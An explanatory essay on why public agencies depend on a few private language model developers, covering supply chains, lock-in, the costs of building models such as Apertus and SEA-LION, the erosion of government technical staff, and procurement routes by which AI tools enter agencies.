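# Why public agencies depend on a few private developers of language models, and what that dependence does

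## What a public agency buys when it buys a language model

A large language model, or language model for short, is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. Public agencies, from county child welfare offices to national ministries, use language models to draft letters, answer enquiries and condense long files. Very few agencies train their own, and most buy one, often as part of another product. Most of those products rely on models from a handful of developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

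*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a concern that private interests will enter public governance through welfare workers' overreliance on AI tools. Most welfare systems lack the resources to develop these tools, so they acquire them from private companies. Restrictive contracts then make it difficult for workers to find out about the model, and workers may come to rely on the tool more than they should. Governments were enthusiastic about the technology when the paper was written. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security published a guide to using it in public service, and Canada's federal government partnered with Cohere, a Canadian developer, to look for uses.

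### Where the claim comes from

Moon and colleagues propose the four-link chain in their discussion, drawing on three earlier works. They did not test it in their experiment, in which they ran an open model over case notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. Their source for the lack of resources is *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021), a survey of the algorithmic systems that governments use in areas such as criminal justice, education and benefits. Levy and colleagues attribute the habit of buying to agencies' limited expertise and money, and warn that policy choices can pass to the seller along with the work. They quote the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who wrote in 2018 of government left "hollowed out, dumb and dark".

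Moon and colleagues cite two works together for everything that happens after the purchase. *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020) compared the data systems of three English local authorities, using freedom of information requests and interviews with five managers and developers. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly directors, managers and technical staff, at three US agencies.

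None of the three works behind this claim is a study of language models. Two came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and made language models available for ordinary offices to buy. The third is from 2024, but the tools its interviewees describe in any detail are predictive, such as a risk score for reports of child maltreatment or a program that assesses the state of roads.

How much that matters depends on the link. Take the inability to build. In the older literature it was a tendency with plain exceptions. Bristol City Council developed its own system, including a model that gave every young person in the city a risk score for sexual exploitation, because it wanted "complete control over everything". Manchester bought an IBM database product off the shelf in 2012 and reworked it without IBM. Of the three English authorities only Hackney, a London borough, contracted a company,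 Xantura, to do the analysis, and it dropped the pilot in late 2019. Two of the three agencies that Kawakami and colleagues studied also built tools in-house. Language models take most of these exceptions away. A council with a few data scientists can fit a risk score to its own records, but it cannot find the computing power, energy and expertise that Moon and colleagues list as the price of a language model. (Oddly, they cite the 2021 survey for this as well. The conclusion is sound, and stronger than its source.)

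There is direct evidence that companies withhold information about their systems, but it comes from few cases. Kawakami and colleagues report that when a city asked a company why its road tool favoured wealthy neighbourhoods, the company answered that this was proprietary. Everything they report about private companies comes from that one city government. In England, Redden and colleagues learned more about the systems that Bristol and Manchester had built or adapted themselves than about Hackney's. Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows much more about a product than the buyer does. The people who failed to get information in these cases were officials and researchers, whereas Moon and colleagues write about workers. It is fair to extend the evidence to workers, since a caseworker can hardly know what her own managers failed to find out.

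Over-reliance is the link with the least evidence. It means accepting a tool's output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have shown it to be wrong. The city officials in the American interviews feared instead that the city as a whole would depend on a company until the company had "a lock with the city". Redden and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, but they cite earlier research and did not observe it themselves.

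The English evidence points to the state's interests at least as much as to private ones. All three systems grew partly out of the Troubled Families Programme, under which central government paid councils that could identify families meeting two of six criteria. Interviewees also named budget cuts as a reason for turning to data. A council can therefore end up with a tool that narrows its view of families even if no company wanted that.

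The claim has changed little since. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on early warning systems controlled by their sellers, describes the same sequence for public institutions generally: agencies short of technical staff see buying as the only viable option, sellers invoke trade secrets, and design choices made inside a company settle matters of policy. These steps also come from earlier literature, so repeating them adds no evidence for the claim.

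### What the program does

A language model works on text in pieces, which are whole words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The program picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the letter or summary is complete. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called parameters. The developer trains the model by adjusting these parameters until its predictions on an enormous body of text come close to what people wrote. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

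A language model composes new text when it summarizes a document, so the summary can leave out a fact that was in the original or include one that was not. A buyer can't find an instruction such as "mention missed appointments first" in the model's parameters, because its behavior is spread across all of those numbers. The model is stored as a very large file. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run it, and everyone else has to send their text to someone who has both.

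### From the chip to the client

A hypothetical county child welfare office has eighty caseworkers. These frontline workers, meaning public employees who deal directly with cases or clients, keep notes on phone calls, home visits, services delivered, and what the children said. Moon and colleagues describe similar notes at the Canadian agency and cite social work research on how hard it is for workers to get through them. When a case at the county office changes hands, the new worker has an afternoon to read three hundred entries, so the office wants a one-page summary of them.

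The county buys the tool through procurement, the rules and steps by which a public body buys goods and services. Its purchasing route, or way of acquiring the tool, is about the easiest available, since the tool is a new feature in case-management software the county already rents. The company behind that software is the supplier, meaning any company that sells an AI product to an agency. Some suppliers are also developers, but this one builds on another company's model.

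A caseworker presses a button to summarize the file of a mother whose son is in foster care. The supplier's software collects the notes and adds an instruction that the supplier wrote, perhaps to produce one page with safety concerns first. It sends the notes and instruction over the internet to the developer's model, which runs in a cloud company's data centre. Seconds later, the model returns a page. The caseworker reads or skims it and saves it to the record, where her supervisor and perhaps a judge will see it. The summary includes the mother's three missed visits in March but omits a February note that her bus line had stopped running.

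| Link | In the county's case | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud companies | Owners of the data centre and makers of its machines | Price and supply of computing; where the notes are processed |
| Developer | Company that trained the model | Training text; what the model tends to stress or refuse; when a version changes or ends |
| Supplier | Case-management software firm | The hidden instruction; the choice of developer; what the worker sees on screen |
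| Agency | County office | Whether to buy; which files go in; rules for using the summaries |
| Frontline worker | Caseworker | Whether to check the page, correct it or throw it away |
| Client | The mother | Very little, and only if she learns that the page exists |

The mother's position is weak even where the law gives her rights. According to the privacy notices of the three English authorities, people could see the data held on them and sometimes correct it. Hackney's notice added that the council was unlikely to change a professional's opinion, though it could note a disagreement. If the county treated the summary as the caseworker's own writing, it might do no more than note the mother's disagreement.

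A few companies are at the top of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists NVIDIA, AMD, TSMC and ASML for chips, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for computing, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and Mistral for models. Some firms appear more than once, since a cloud company may also train models and sell finished applications. Nearly all AI products depend on the big cloud companies, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), and the same companies often supply the services in between, such as monitoring and data processing.

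Many suppliers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on examples from their own field. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data. The supplier provides the data and knowledge of the field, while the developer provides the base model and the computers for the extra training, and earns money from both. A supplier that has tuned its summariser this way has put its own work into a model held on the developer's computers.

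*AI Supply Chains* (2025) represents the arrangement as a directed graph, a diagram with a point for each component and an arrow to every component that uses it. The county has an agreement with the supplier, one arrow away, but normally has none with the developer, two arrows away, whose decisions still affect it. A flaw in a model update can spread along the arrows into many products, and the firms along the way may communicate badly or not at all. The county's summaries could suddenly change in character even though nobody in the office or at the supplier had changed anything.

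### Over the internet or on one's own machines

The county has bought access to a model over the internet. The notes leave the building, the parameters stay with the developer, and the developer can alter or withdraw the model. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters an agency can download and run on its own computers. Moon and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, locally because their case notes were highly sensitive. If the county did the same, its notes would stay in the office and the model would stay the same until the county chose to replace it. The county would need in-house capacity, meaning its own staff and equipment to test, run or adapt AI tools.

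Running the model locally shortens the supply chain but doesn't eliminate it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes the organisations that use computing infrastructure from those that host it, those that set it up and those that make the hardware and platforms. With a machine in its own basement, the county is both user and host, but it still needs a firm to install the machine and still buys from several manufacturers. The model's behaviour still depends on how Meta or another developer trained it. In a halfway arrangement, the supplier might run an open-weight model on rented cloud machines, so that the notes leave the county but never reach the developer.

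### Dependence, lock-in and power imbalance

Discussions of these purchases tend to conflate dependence, lock-in and power imbalance. An agency is dependent on something when it would find it hard to do without it. It is locked in when it stays with a supplier because the switching cost exceeds the gain from leaving. The switching cost includes everything the agency must spend or lose in the change, including money, time, retraining, data conversion and interrupted service. A power imbalance exists when one side can set the terms.

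Dependence, lock-in and power imbalance do not always occur together. The county office depends completely on electricity, but where a regulator controls the price and customers can change company, the office is not locked in and the company has little power over it. A company can have more power than an agency before the agency has bought anything. Officials told Kawakami and colleagues that if they wrote strict terms into a contract, companies could decline to sign and sell to someone else. Lock-in can also bind both sides. If the county were the software firm's largest customer, moving its records might take two years, but losing the county might put the firm out of business, so neither could dictate much to the other.

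The summariser could lead to dependence, lock-in and an imbalance between the agency and its supplier. Dependence would develop through routine, as workers stopped writing handover notes themselves and relied on the summariser. Lock-in would follow if years of corrected summaries existed only in the supplier's format. The imbalance would exist from the start, because eighty users are a small account for the supplier.

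The conditions can also arise at different points in the supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* points out that developers that bundle tools and specialised features with their models can lock in the firms that build on them. The county might then be free to change suppliers even if its current supplier is locked in to one developer. It might also find that its new supplier uses the same developer's model.

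European evidence suggests that the technology does not make any of this inevitable. AUTO-WELF's *Curtail public dependencies of private tech*, a policy brief from a three-year project on automated welfare in eight countries, lists as separate problems the state's loss of control over infrastructure, its growing dependency on large technology companies, and its lock-in to particular products, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. AUTO-WELF found that private firms often provide the infrastructure underneath welfare systems, especially in the Nordic countries and less so in Austria and Germany, where data protection weighs heavily. The brief gives no figures for this difference, so its size is unclear. It recommends public investment in European technology to reduce dependence, and a requirement that systems be able to exchange data, which would make it easier to switch suppliers.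 The second measure would help the county office change its software firm, but the office would still rely on the same few developers.

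## Why most agencies cannot build their own models

The county office would need its own model to be completely independent of the big developers. But "building" a model can mean anything from months of work on a supercomputer to connecting a finished model to the office's files, and an agency that could never do the supercomputer work may well be able to connect a finished model.

### What building involves

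The hardest way is to start from nothing. In pretraining, as developers call it, the parameters start out random and the model works through trillions of tokens, or pieces of text. The work runs on GPUs, chips that do very many multiplications at once, and developers measure it in GPU hours, one chip running for one hour. Switzerland's public universities did this for Apertus, a model they released in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, went through 15 trillion tokens on up to 4,096 GPUs and used about 6 million GPU hours. They estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. (That many chips for 90 days comes to 8.8 million GPU hours. The lower figure leaves out failures and downtime.)

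Few developers publish what it costs to train their models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the specifications of 25 models but gives a dollar figure for the full training run of only two. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 5.576 million dollars for its V3 model, and the run for Olmo 3.1, an American research model, cost about 2.75 million. Both figures work out to two dollars per GPU hour, a rate that would put the Apertus run at 12 million dollars. The paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the computing for a whole project, including experiments, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run. For Apertus, that would be 14 to 48 million dollars, excluding salaries.

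Engineers' salaries matter because computers often fail during training at this scale. Engineers at the Swiss supercomputing centre had to work around a fault in the chips' driver software that slowed training unpredictably, and patch the operating system to stop computers crashing. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained the largest Llama 3 model.

An agency can skip most of this by taking an open-weight model and continuing the pretraining on its own texts. Singapore did so for the third version of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. The largest model in that version needed 200 billion further tokens and roughly 76,000 GPU hours, which would be about 150,000 dollars at the same hourly rate. Apertus took nearly a hundred times as much computing. Text can be harder to find than chips, since a small language may have very little text online.

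Fine-tuning, which the county's supplier might do already, uses pairs of a request and a good answer. SEA-LION's third version took nearly 17 million pairs, because it had to hold a general conversation in many languages. An office that only wants a summariser needs far fewer, but experienced caseworkers would have to write them, and the pairs would contain families' records. The computing is modest. For a SEA-LION model with 9 billion parameters Lu and colleagues list 1,350 GPU hours on eight GPUs, about a week's work. (They also list 200 billion tokens of further pretraining, which eight chips could hardly get through in a week, so the hours probably cover the fine-tuning alone.)

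An agency can also use an already trained model without changing its parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the agency's documents for passages relevant to a question and sends them to the model with the question, so that the model can use them in its answer. The agency needs well-organised documents, someone to set up the search, and someone to check the answers. According to Lu and colleagues, SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way, 62.5 times as fast as before.

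Even modest projects can fail. New York City spent over 600,000 dollars on a chatbot for legal questions and shut it down because the advice was unreliable. Lu and colleagues count the chatbot as internally developed, but the money would have covered less than a quarter of the Olmo training run, so the city presumably built it on an existing model.

### A framework for governments

Lu and colleagues arrange a government's options on a scale from buying a model to building one. A government can pay for each use of a commercial model over the internet, or rent a private copy that does not change without notice. It can license a company's model and tune it in a secure environment, connect a bought model to its own documents, or form a partnership, as France and Germany did in November 2025 with the developer Mistral AI and the software company SAP. It can also adapt an open-weight model or pretrain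 its own. Control, cost and the skill required all increase toward the building end of the scale.

Under the framework, a government then weighs each choice on seven criteria: sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, national resources, fit with the country's language and law, and how fast the technology changes. The framework has no scoring, so two governments could apply it conscientiously and reach opposite decisions. Its most useful idea is probably "capability debt". People learn to train models by doing it, so a government that puts it off may find it harder to catch up later, even if chips have become cheaper. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend small training pilots and national test sets for countries that buy for now, along with agreed triggers for revisiting the decision, such as a supplier's price rise.

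Several members of the team led or helped to lead Apertus or SEA-LION, so they know the costs at first hand and have some stake in the case for public models. They are also writing for whole states, and they use "government" to include national universities, state-backed institutes and companies over which the state has real influence. Their scheme does not include a county welfare office as a possible builder, and neither of their two main examples came from an agency that delivers a service.

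### Apertus and SEA-LION

The opening of Alps, a public supercomputer with nearly 11,000 GPUs, prompted the Swiss to build their own model, because researchers wanted to find out whether the machine could handle work on this scale. *Apertus*, the launch statement from EPFL, one of the two federal institutes of technology behind the model, credits over 10 million GPU hours from the national supercomputing centre and money from the ETH Board, which oversees the institutes. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme that includes Apertus, puts that money at 20 million francs and counts more than 800 researchers. If a GPU hour is worth two dollars, the computing time and the money together come to a little over 40 million dollars, though that total covers all the programme's models. For Apertus itself, Hernández-Cano and colleagues list a core team of 17 and some 70 other contributors.

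The Swiss team also published a comparison of Apertus with models that companies had released for anyone to download. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, Apertus scored 69.6 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 87.5. On school mathematics problems the scores were 77.6 and 94.8. Llama was ahead even on the Swiss team's own set of questions about Switzerland, by 74.3 to 67.2. Apertus scored higher on a test of everyday common sense, by 78.1 to 70.1, and had the best average on cultural knowledge among models whose data and code are also public. Lu and colleagues describe the aim as staying within "striking distance" of the best open models, which is a generous description given the 18-point gap on MMLU. The comparison leaves out the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sold only as a service.

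Apertus does have advantages over Llama. It was trained only on openly available text in more than 1,800 languages, excluding websites whose owners had opted out, and anyone can inspect the data recipe and the training code. A public body that has to explain its tools in court might well accept a lower exam score in return. The canton of Ticino runs its own translation service on Apertus so that sensitive documents do not go to a commercial provider. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) introduced a version that also handles images and sound, and quoted Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

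Singapore's government funded the SEA-LION language models mainly so that its own people would learn to train models. The team pretrained the first version from scratch, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and released it in late 2023. It had little choice, because the licence on Meta's first LLaMA model ruled out commercial use. Once companies began to offer better licence terms, the team switched to adapting open models. Full pretraining had become too expensive for a government group, and the team had limited text it could legally use. It then reduced its largest model from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters because users in the region could not afford to run the bigger one.

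SEA-LION's third version therefore includes models that Meta and Google pretrained. Singapore controls its copies and can keep them indefinitely, but it did not choose most of the text they were trained on. The data the team added was also expensive. Material on rural farming or the lives of migrant workers did not exist online, so people had to collect it in interviews, and copyright owners raised their prices after some well-known lawsuits.

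The practitioners say newcomers underestimate the software that keeps a large training run going, which nobody sells off the shelf. To estimate a budget, they suggest looking at the market value of companies that have trained comparable models. They admit this is a crude measure, since market value also reflects a company's customers and investors' expectations, but it is a warning against budgeting for GPU hours alone. They mainly advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing open model.

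### Spreading the cost

The same sum can be ruinous for a council and trivial for a nation. Suppose an agency spends an amount F on training a model and can use it for T years before it is out of date. The agency has n staff. Running the model costs c per head each year, and a subscription to a commercial tool costs p per head each year. Over the whole period building costs F + c × n × T, and subscribing costs p × n × T. Divide both by n × T, and building is cheaper only if

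F / (n × T) + c < p

If training a model costs an illustrative 50 million dollars (F) and the model is used for two years (T), the training cost per head is 12,500 dollars a year for an agency with 2,000 staff and 12.50 dollars a year for a government with 2 million. Two years is a generous assumption, because commercial developers often replace or retire a version within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues. The table gives the yearly training cost per head, in dollars, for the illustrative figure and for two based on documented training runs.

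| Training cost F | 80 staff | 2,000 staff | 2 million staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million (illustrative) | 312,500 | 12,500 | 12.50 |
| 5.576 million (DeepSeek V3, final run only) | 34,850 | 1,394 | 1.39 |
| 152,000 (SEA-LION's third version, largest model, computing at 2 dollars per GPU hour) | 950 | 38 | 0.04 |

If a subscription cost 240 dollars a year per employee and running the agency's own model cost 40 (both figures are invented), building a model would save money above 125,000 staff in the top row, about 14,000 in the middle row and 380 in the bottom row. A large ministry could have more than 14,000 staff, but that threshold is based only on the cost of DeepSeek's final training run, which excludes experiments and salaries, and the ministry would need engineers as good as DeepSeek's.

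Running costs also matter more as the number of users grows. *With love, from Switzerland* reports that Public AI, which serves Apertus to the international public, set aside over 115,000 GPU hours for a single month, about what it thinks a city the size of Geneva uses. At two dollars per GPU hour and some 200,000 inhabitants, that is roughly 14 dollars per person per year, more than the training cost in the top right corner of the table. Amazon Web Services was listed first among the partners that provided the machines.

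The formula treats the two tools as equally good. If the home-made one is clearly worse, staff will drift to the commercial one and the agency will pay for both. The formula also leaves out the value of control, which was the reason the Swiss built Apertus. Agencies can raise n by sharing a model, for example through a national project. An agency that only downloads and runs an open-weight model has no training cost.

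A medium-sized council can afford the computing needed to adapt a model, but staff cost more. Employing one engineer for two years at 150,000 dollars a year, another invented figure, would cost twice as much as SEA-LION's GPU time.

### How governments lost their engineers

The United States has the best-documented case of a government that stopped keeping skilled technical staff. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, trace a legal preference for private suppliers back to 1979. Under White House guidance, agencies may make a product themselves only where the work is "inherently governmental". The rule rests on the beliefs that government cannot innovate and that it should not compete with its citizens. They argue that this led to an elaborate system for buying tools and very little money for making them. In-house skill now varies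 widely, and smaller agencies often have none even where their work is critical.

Mullins (2026), in *From Customer to Hostage*, argues that Washington came to buy technology as if it were pencils or office furniture and to see its own part in the work as unimportant. Her main example is a US Air Force logistics system. In 2004 the Air Force turned to Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation for software meant to replace more than 250 older systems serving over 250,000 users, according to an insider's account in SupplyChainBrain. It cancelled the programme eight years later, after spending a billion dollars. A Senate report blamed the Air Force for ignoring principles that had worked in private companies. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, found a deeper cause, that people "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying".

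Mullins takes the institute's side, but the institute added that the project was so large that possibly nobody in the world knew how long it would take or what it would cost. The insider, who had spent 26 years on the Air Force's supply chain and more than four on the contractor's side of this programme, blamed its excessive scope and leaders too junior to give orders to everyone involved. Better engineers in the Air Force might not have rescued the system, but they might have persuaded their superiors to attempt something smaller. The Air Force was buying this system, so the case is evidence that an agency without expertise buys badly as well as being unable to build.

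Pay makes the loss of engineers hard to reverse. Burton (2025), in *Vendor capture and the limits of fast government reform*, draws on his time as a US Treasury official who monitored technology projects at the tax service. He writes that agencies often have a few excellent engineers who each look after several systems and are about to retire. A supplier hires one of them for far more than the government paid, and within months the engineer is working on the same system for the supplier. Some agencies know so little about their own systems that they ask suppliers to draft the requirements for the next contract. Burton does not count such cases, and they come from one career, though it spanned defence, intelligence and civilian agencies.

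The Obama administration tried to rebuild in-house expertise by setting up two teams of technologists, the US Digital Service and 18F, to help other agencies. Both outgrew their original role as stopgaps, but Cohen and colleagues judged in 2024 that they had still not corrected the imbalance. In early 2025 the Trump administration dissolved 18F. *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential*, published in Communications of the ACM, reported that more than 20 people had resigned from the Digital Service within a month and that the government had fired another 40. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reported that the small federal team that checks the security of cloud services was an early target of the same cuts.

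No pay scale would let an agency of 2,000 people pretrain a competitive model, and even an agency with excellent engineers would still face the barrier in the top row of the table. The loss of expertise does explain why so many agencies cannot adapt an open model, connect one to their files, or test one they have bought. Bristol built its own risk models, which suggests that a local authority can keep people with some of these skills if it wants to.

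### When buying is the right choice

Nearly every organisation buys its general-purpose software, and Cohen and colleagues agree that a government has no reason to manufacture its own furniture or personal computers. The American preference for buying was partly a response to waste. We the Builders' *What is procurement* reports that, before Congress passed the Clinger-Cohen Act, the 1996 law on federal technology purchases, a task force had found agencies paying high prices for custom programs when they could have bought finished ones. The argument for buying is stronger for language models, because a developer can spread its training cost over millions of customers. Switzerland and Singapore both use commercial models alongside their own.

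The argument for relying on companies' models holds for work that many organisations do similarly, such as drafting routine letters or translating between major languages, as long as the data are not sensitive and the agency can change supplier without great expense. It is weaker where companies have little reason to do the work well. For example, serving Khmer and Lao speakers is not very profitable, and a general model may answer a legal question using assumptions from another country's law.

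The case for buying also assumes that the buyer can judge the product. NASA bought parts for the Mercury space programme that it could not make, but its engineers had worked closely on their design, as Brookings' *Hoping for the best with IT outsourcing* points out. Mullins cites a 2007 McKinsey study in which the best-performing banks outsourced selectively and spent less on outside technology than the others. That is a correlation, and well-run banks may simply do both. Britain broke up its largest government IT contracts about a decade ago, and Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up Big IT* (2025) quotes the view that this works "when departments have the skills to manage it".

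If the county office wanted help with its newsletter, it could buy a subscription and would not need to evaluate the model. If it wanted summaries of foster-care files, it would need someone to check a sample of them against the original notes and count what the model had left out. An experienced caseworker and an analyst could do that in a few weeks without knowing how to train a model.

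## How language models enter an agency

The hypothetical county office got its summariser as a new button in software it already rented, without having looked for a language model. Procurement rules, however, assume that an agency works out what it needs before any supplier delivers anything.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is the closest look at how AI gets into local government. It is based on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Eleven worked in IT departments, five in innovation offices, two in budget departments and one in human resources. The researchers started with people they knew in four cities, who put them in touch with three more cities. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could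 get them. The sample leans towards large cities and includes no caseworkers, suppliers or residents. In the interviews, AI meant any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including gunshot detectors and licence-plate readers as well as chatbots.

### The ordinary tender

A tender is a competition for a public contract. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes a tender in six steps, if scoring the offers and choosing a winner count separately. If the county had bought its summariser by tender, the purchase would have gone roughly as follows.

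1. Caseworkers and managers write down the problem, which is that nobody can read three hundred entries in an afternoon, and decide whether software is the answer.
2. The county publishes a request for proposals, a document that states what it needs and invites suppliers to answer.
3. Staff score the answers. In one of the seven cities, ten employees had each given every supplier between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan.
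4. The scorers meet, ask the best two or three suppliers for a live demonstration, and choose a winner.
5. The county and the winner negotiate a contract, which fixes the price, the supplier's duties and who pays if a family sues. In some places the elected council has to approve it.
6. The county trains its caseworkers, switches the tool on and keeps an eye on how it performs.

The county can ask about the model at every step. It can require test results that show which facts the summaries leave out, count those results when it scores bids, and require the supplier to give notice before switching to another developer.

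Tenders also have weaknesses. The seven cities bought AI under the same rules as pencils and school buses. Their usual questions about software covered security, ease of use and compatibility with other systems, and were based on the assumption that a program does what its makers specified. One team bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers with the supplier. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system, and several officials regretted the terms once harm had appeared.

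### Ways around the tender

| Purchasing route | Steps the agency usually skips | Who writes the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Another government's contract | Request for proposals, scoring, choice of winner, most of the negotiation | The first buyer and the supplier |
| Purchase under a cost threshold | The same, and in some cities any check by IT staff | The supplier |
| Free or donated tool | Often everything before use | The supplier |
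| AI feature added to existing software | Everything before use | The parties to the old contract, which may not mention AI |
| Central deal for all departments | Request for proposals, scoring, choice of winner, negotiation | A central buyer and the supplier |
| Agreement outside the normal contracting rules | The standard clauses, and sometimes open competition | The agency and the supplier, from scratch |

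Sharing contracts is a long-accepted practice among governments. One government runs a tender, and others buy from the winner at the same price, which American officials call piggybacking. A city chief information officer told researchers that his city was "very heavily incentivised" to buy from state contracts, because the state gets low prices and has already done the compliance work. The main channel for sharing among US states is ValuePoint, a programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) analysed a 2023 list of state AI contracts from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, and found that more than four in five had gone through ValuePoint.

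Suppliers do compete for a ValuePoint contract, but they compete once, on questions that a single lead state has chosen. Later buyers often take the contract as it stands. The average contract on the list ran for seven years, so a question the lead state forgot to ask can stay unasked in dozens of places for most of a decade. (Given its date, the list probably contains few language models.)

Small purchases don't go through competitive bidding. Local rules let employees spend up to a set amount at their own discretion, often on a government credit card. "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards," one chief data officer said. A procurement director explained that the thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a worse guide to risk for chatbots than for stationery, because a caseworker can paste a child's whole file into a chatbot that may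 cost less than an office chair. One city's pilot of generative AI cost five dollars. In another city, the IT department often learned of purchases below the threshold only after employees had made them.

A free tool does not even leave a credit card bill. An employee in one city used a free transcription service whose supplier could have kept residents' information to improve its models. Agencies also get free tools as gifts or through research projects with universities. Palantir, an American data company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as philanthropy. Johnson and colleagues cite the Australian state of Victoria, which ordered a ban in 2024 after a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court case.

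An agency has the least to decide when a language model arrives as the county's did, as a feature added to software already under contract. *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Eslami, Heidari and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments by the same team, gives Microsoft's Copilot assistant as an example. It also describes a variant that is harder to notice, in which a supplier uses AI to do work the agency hired it for. For instance, a consultant might draft the county's annual report with a language model without anyone at the county using one. Federal agencies get unrequested features too. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. A city may be unable to refuse a new feature, since some suppliers would not let their customers opt out.

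Officials plan and negotiate central deals far from the office that will use the tool. The General Services Administration (GSA) launched its OneGov programme in April 2025. In July the White House budget office told agencies to bring more of their buying to GSA, and by August GSA had reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that cover all federal agencies. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, published in November 2025, describes a similar move to central buying elsewhere. It draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts in the United States, Europe and beyond.

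The Open Contracting Partnership found that public bodies were mostly buying ready-made licences for writing assistants, data analysis and document management, often through a cloud or office package they already had, and that few were commissioning their own systems. A central IT office may hold the licences while each agency decides how to use them, and nobody is clearly responsible for making sure the licences suit those uses. In a poll the Partnership quotes, over 60 per cent of public servants had experimented with AI, but only 35 per cent had received any guidance.

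The argument for central deals is bargaining power, since a national government might be able to dictate terms to a developer when a county with eighty users cannot. British MPs have reported complaints that a few large technology companies dominate the AI market, and they quoted an official review that found government was wasting the advantage of its size, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. But if the office that negotiates a central deal chooses badly, its mistake affects every agency that relies on the deal. A senior GSA official compared the present market to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. GSA's agreements with three rival developers spread that risk, at least among companies.

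Some agreements fall outside the contracting rules. The US Defense Department can use "other transaction agreements" for research and prototypes, and in July 2025 it signed four with leading AI companies, each worth up to 200 million dollars. The Air Force used a partnership agreement with a non-profit institute to support its own chatbot, similar to ChatGPT. Companies that rarely sell to government like these arrangements because they don't have to set up special accounting systems or accept the usual terms on intellectual property. But the public loses protections that an ordinary contract includes by default unless officials remember to add them. A welfare office is unlikely to be able to use other transaction agreements, since Congress authorizes only certain agencies to sign them. The Department of Homeland Security lost that authority in October 2024.

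### How much arrives outside the tender

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches the cities by routes other than a tender. They did not count purchases, and a count would have been difficult. In one city, an employee believed the city had never bought anything with AI in it, but colleagues said it had. The 2024 version of the study has "many" acquisitions happening outside the tender, which the final version changes to "most". The closest evidence to a measurement comes from one participant with years in IT procurement, who said the vast majority of the software purchases had been too small to need a request for proposals.

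It is plausible that most language models enter agencies without a tender, because companies offer them through free accounts, cheap subscriptions and upgrades to office software. A city that wants gunshot sensors on its lamp posts, by contrast, has to sign a sizeable contract. The share that arrives without a tender has probably grown since the interviews ended in June 2024, because the federal central deals came later and many suppliers have since built language models into their existing products.

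Much of the work on making public AI safer focuses on tenders. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments started by San José, publishes a fact sheet of questions for suppliers and a set of contract clauses, and several cities have copied parts of both. Neither helps when an employee buys a tool by card, because the employee accepts the supplier's online terms. They also don't help when a city adopts a shared contract unchanged.

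Three of the seven cities responded by setting up a review that applies even when nothing is bought. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form, and IT staff assess the risk. "It doesn't matter [to us] if it's free or not," said a privacy specialist in one of them. Another city put its review inside the online purchasing system that employees already used, which made an analyst there fairly confident of catching every AI system. She may have been too confident, since employees can use a free website without going through the purchasing system. A different city tried surveying employees anonymously about the tools they used, so that they could answer without fear of punishment. In some cities the reviewers could only advise, and purchases that failed their standards went ahead.

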